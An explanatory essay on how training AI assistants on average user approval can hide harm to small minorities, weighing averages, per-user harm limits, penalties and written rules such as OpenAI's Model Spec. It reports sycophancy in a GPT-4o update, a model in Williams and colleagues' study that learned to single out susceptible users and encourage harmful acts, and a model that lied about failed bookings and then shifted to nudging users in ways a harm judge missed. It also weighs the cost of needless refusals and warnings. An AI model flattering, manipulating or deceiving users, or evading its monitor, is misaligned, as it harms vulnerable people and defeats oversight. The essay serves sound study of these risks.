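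Even with personalisation, someone has to decide which users to prioritise when collecting comparisons, because labelling budgets are limited and people with unusual preferences are the hardest to learn about. *Who Should We Listen to More?* treats this as a welfare problem and chooses which users' feedback to buy based on how much it would improve the model's estimate of each user's preferences.

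In other cases people have to share one answer. In the simplest example in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper, a government vehicle delivers goods to two groups but can take only one route. A translation of a law, a summary for a committee or a reply in a group chat also has several readers who want different things. An assistant with no information about a new user also needs a default.

A shared rule is also necessary when an answer affects people other than the user. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness alone, the share of harmless answers on one test set fell from 69% to 39%. A user who puts no weight on harmlessness may be happy with that model, but its answers may harm someone else. The developer can let users choose how long or how friendly their answers are, but still has to set one limit on dangerous help for everyone, and people will disagree about where it should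 be.

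## What happens when a deployed assistant is tuned on its users' average approval?

Suppose an update to an AI assistant raises approval by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, among 99.93% of its users and harms the other 0.07%. The majority's gains add 0.009993 to the average. The average would fall only if each harmed user lost more than 0.009993/0.0007, or about 14. Nobody can lose more than 1, so the average rises however badly the update harms the minority.

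In the table, everybody starts at 0.7 and the harmed users fall to 0.2.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| 99th percentile (the utility that 99% of users reach or exceed) | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Average of the worst-off 1% | 0.700 | 0.674 |
| Worst-off user | 0.700 | 0.200 |

The tail average falls because the harmed users make up 7% of the worst-off 1%, but it would have risen if each of them had lost less than about 0.13. A rule that nobody may fall below 0.5 blocks the update, however much everyone else gains.

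A utilitarian might blame the scale instead of the average. Each harm has to be about 1,400 times as large as each benefit to cancel out the gains. A suicide may well be more than 1,400 times as bad as a friendlier tone is good, in which case average welfare falls even though the average on the 0-to-1 scale rises. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks have the same defect, because they don't record how large a harm or benefit is.

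### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because these changes were made at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the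 clicks.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, it could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

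A small trial is a poor way to detect harm to very few people. Suppose 50,000 users try a new model, another 50,000 keep the old one, and about half of each group approve. Chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 0.3 percentage points between the two approval rates. If 35 of the new model's users (0.07%) switched from approval to disapproval, its approval rate would fall by only 0.07 points.

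However, OpenAI doesn't report that the harm in April fell on a small group. The model became more sycophantic in general, and the trial users liked it. The episode is therefore better evidence that approval can be a bad measure of users' wellbeing than that the average hid harm to a minority. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives a similar diagnosis, blaming too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It adds that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

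OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some users an optional early trial. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, so high average approval in user trials can no longer outweigh them.

### What users click on

In a more controlled experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to one kind of approval, a heart that users could add to a message. Users did this about once in a thousand messages. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

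In a trial with real users and at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one trained without hearts, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. The model's tone became more bubbly, and too much training on hearts could lead it to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The model that predicted hearts also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom give them hearts.

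*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chatbot already in public use, describes other biases. People often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model of their clicks favours long answers over questions. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The developers judged these click models unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

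Ranking candidate answers still applies some pressure toward those the scoring model rates highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the number of candidates as a measure of that pressure. If each candidate has a one in ten chance of being flattering and the scoring model always scores flattering answers highest, choosing the best of 4 candidates gives a flattering answer 34% of the time, and choosing the best of 16 does so 81% of the time.

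### Training that singles out susceptible users

In all these cases, the assistant's manner changed for users in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on approval can also produce a model that behaves well towards nearly everyone and harmfully towards a few.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used language models to simulate the users. In one scenario, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or violence. Most of the simulated users were independent-minded and gave sensible feedback, but the rest were susceptible and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Each user came with a short description that hinted at their character. In every round of training, the researchers collected conversations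 and the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then made approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until approval stopped rising.

The model learned to encourage susceptible users within a few rounds when all users were susceptible. When only 2% were, it learned to identify them from the descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening with even smaller minorities.

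This is a different failure from the one in the opening example, because here the harmed users also approve. If the model had to give everybody the same answer, the 98% would have voted down the harmful one. Since it could tell users apart, it could get approval from both groups by answering them differently. Neither group max-min training on the same clicks nor a floor on approval would help, because the susceptible users look as satisfied as anybody. To protect these users, a developer needs some measure of how they fare other than their own clicks.

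Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer could have concluded that the model was safer.

Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers designed the simulated susceptible users to reward harm, and all the models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The experiments show that a model trained on user approval can learn to identify and exploit a tiny minority of users, but they don't measure how often real users reward harm.

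*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

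The researchers also used artificial prompts to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user. The study mostly measures potential for harm, though some users said they regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The study supports the assumption in Williams and colleagues' experiments that some people approve of answers that are bad for them, but it doesn't show that training on approval made Claude give such answers.

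### How many users might be at risk

The 0.07% in the opening example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of mental health problems when they use ChatGPT. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, cites that figure alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. The last column of the table multiplies each estimate by the same total.

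| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The table counts people who show signs of distress, which is common in any large population, and doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change the estimates a lot because these conversations are so rare. Still, half a million people is a large group, and it barely affects an average over 800 million.

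### Limits that gains elsewhere can't buy out

A developer can keep the average as the goal but restrict how it may be achieved. Write π for the model's way of answering, uᵢ(π) for user i's utility, and hᵢ(π) for the chance that the assistant does user i serious harm. The constrained problem is to

maximise the average of uᵢ(π) over all users, subject to hᵢ(π) ≤ ε for every user i,

where ε is a small number. The words "for every user" are essential. If the developer limited only the average chance of harm to 0.1%, a model that was certain to harm one user in a thousand would pass.

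The alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm and maximise

the average of uᵢ(π) − λ × the average of hᵢ(π),

where λ is the price the developer puts on harm. In the opening example, if harm is certain for the 0.07%, a penalty blocks the update only when λ is above about 14. If the update had given everyone else 0.05 instead of 0.01, λ would have to be above 71. The constraint blocks both versions.

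A limit on the risk of serious harm and a penalty on that risk can lead to the same choice until users' preferences change. Suppose the developer chooses how agreeable the assistant is, from x = 0 to x = 1. Agreeableness adds 0.01x to average utility and gives each user a 0.001x² chance of serious harm. If the limit is 10 in a million, the developer can set x no higher than 0.1. A penalty of λ = 50 times the risk also leads to x = 0.1, which maximizes 0.01x − 50 × 0.001x². If users come to value agreeableness twice as much, x stays at 0.1 under the limit but rises to 0.2 under the penalty, which raises the risk to 40 in a million.

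The developer could restore the original result by raising λ to 100. A common way to solve constrained problems is to adjust λ automatically, raising it when harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm is below the limit. The two methods are therefore closely related mathematically, but the developer fixes the permitted amount of harm in the constrained method and the weight on harm in the penalty method. Han and colleagues fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety, as in the penalty method, and both scores fell once the model could also earn reward from hearts.

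Once the risk is below the limit ε, the developer has no incentive to reduce it further. A penalty on any remaining harm would provide that incentive, so it makes sense to use both. The limit can't be zero, because only an assistant that does almost nothing is certain never to harm anyone. Even a weekly risk of one in a million per user would mean about 800 people harmed each week among 800 million users.

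The hardest part is estimating hᵢ. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to judge the training conversations for harm. In some runs they discarded the conversations it judged harmful, which is somewhat like a limit. In another they kept them as examples of what to avoid, which is closer to a penalty. Both approaches often reduced harm, and neither was clearly better.

In a scenario where a booking tool always failed, the model originally learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When the judge was used to discard bad training examples, the model stopped lying and instead nudged people away from booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. Discarding examples restricts what a model learns from rather than what it may do, so the experiment is a weak test of true constraints. But it shows that a limit protects people only from harms the developer can recognise.

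### Written rules as limits

AI companies also set limits in words. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behaviour, is structured much like the constrained problem. No user or developer can override its top-level "root" rules, most of which are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rank below them, in that order, along with many defaults that people can change. Within these rules, the model should help people as they wish and refuse a request only when the rules require it. If two root rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing, so it always has a permitted option.

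OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The rules still combine fixed limits with judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm now means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need judgement because they will face situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

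The new edition also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but the decision remains theirs. This guidance suits cases like the regretted messages in Sharma and colleagues' study, where a blanket ban on drafting emotional messages would be absurd.

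Written limits depend on how well the company enforces them. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but it released a sycophantic model because its pre-release tests didn't cover that rule. The company says its current models still don't fully follow the Spec. OpenAI can also reclassify a rule. Mowshowitz found the most serious prohibitions unchanged in the new edition, but OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling an action's side effects from the root level to one that users can override.

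### What limits cost everyone else

The main objection to strict limits is that they make an assistant worse for the many people who don't need them. This objection is stronger because so few people are at risk. Suppose a detector flags 95% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Among a million users, 700 show such signs and the detector finds 665 of them. It also flags 9,993 others, or about 15 for each person it correctly identifies. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its article on sensitive conversations, and accepts some false alarms to find enough of the people at risk.

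The harm from false alarms depends on how the assistant responds to them. If it adds a sentence about a helpline, and this lowers each wrongly flagged user's utility by 0.01, the total loss is about 100 units. If it refuses to continue and each of them loses 0.1, the total is about 1,000, which is more than the 665 units it could gain by preventing all 665 people from falling from 1 to 0. Someone who thinks a 0-to-1 scale understates the worst harms could still favour refusal, but should at least want to know how many people it inconveniences.

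OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model made responses that fall short of its guidelines 65–80% less common in sensitive conversations, but it gives no matching estimate of how often other users received needless warnings or refusals. Even a careful reviewer would find these hard to count, since clinicians who judged the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Approval data can't identify them either, because users tend to react badly to justified refusals too.

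Some limits take very little away from other users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The assistant says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise, suggests people to contact, and keeps talking. Hardly anyone loses anything useful when an assistant won't confirm such a belief. A ban on discussing suicide would take away far more, because the assistant would also have to turn away nurses, novelists and people worried about a friend.
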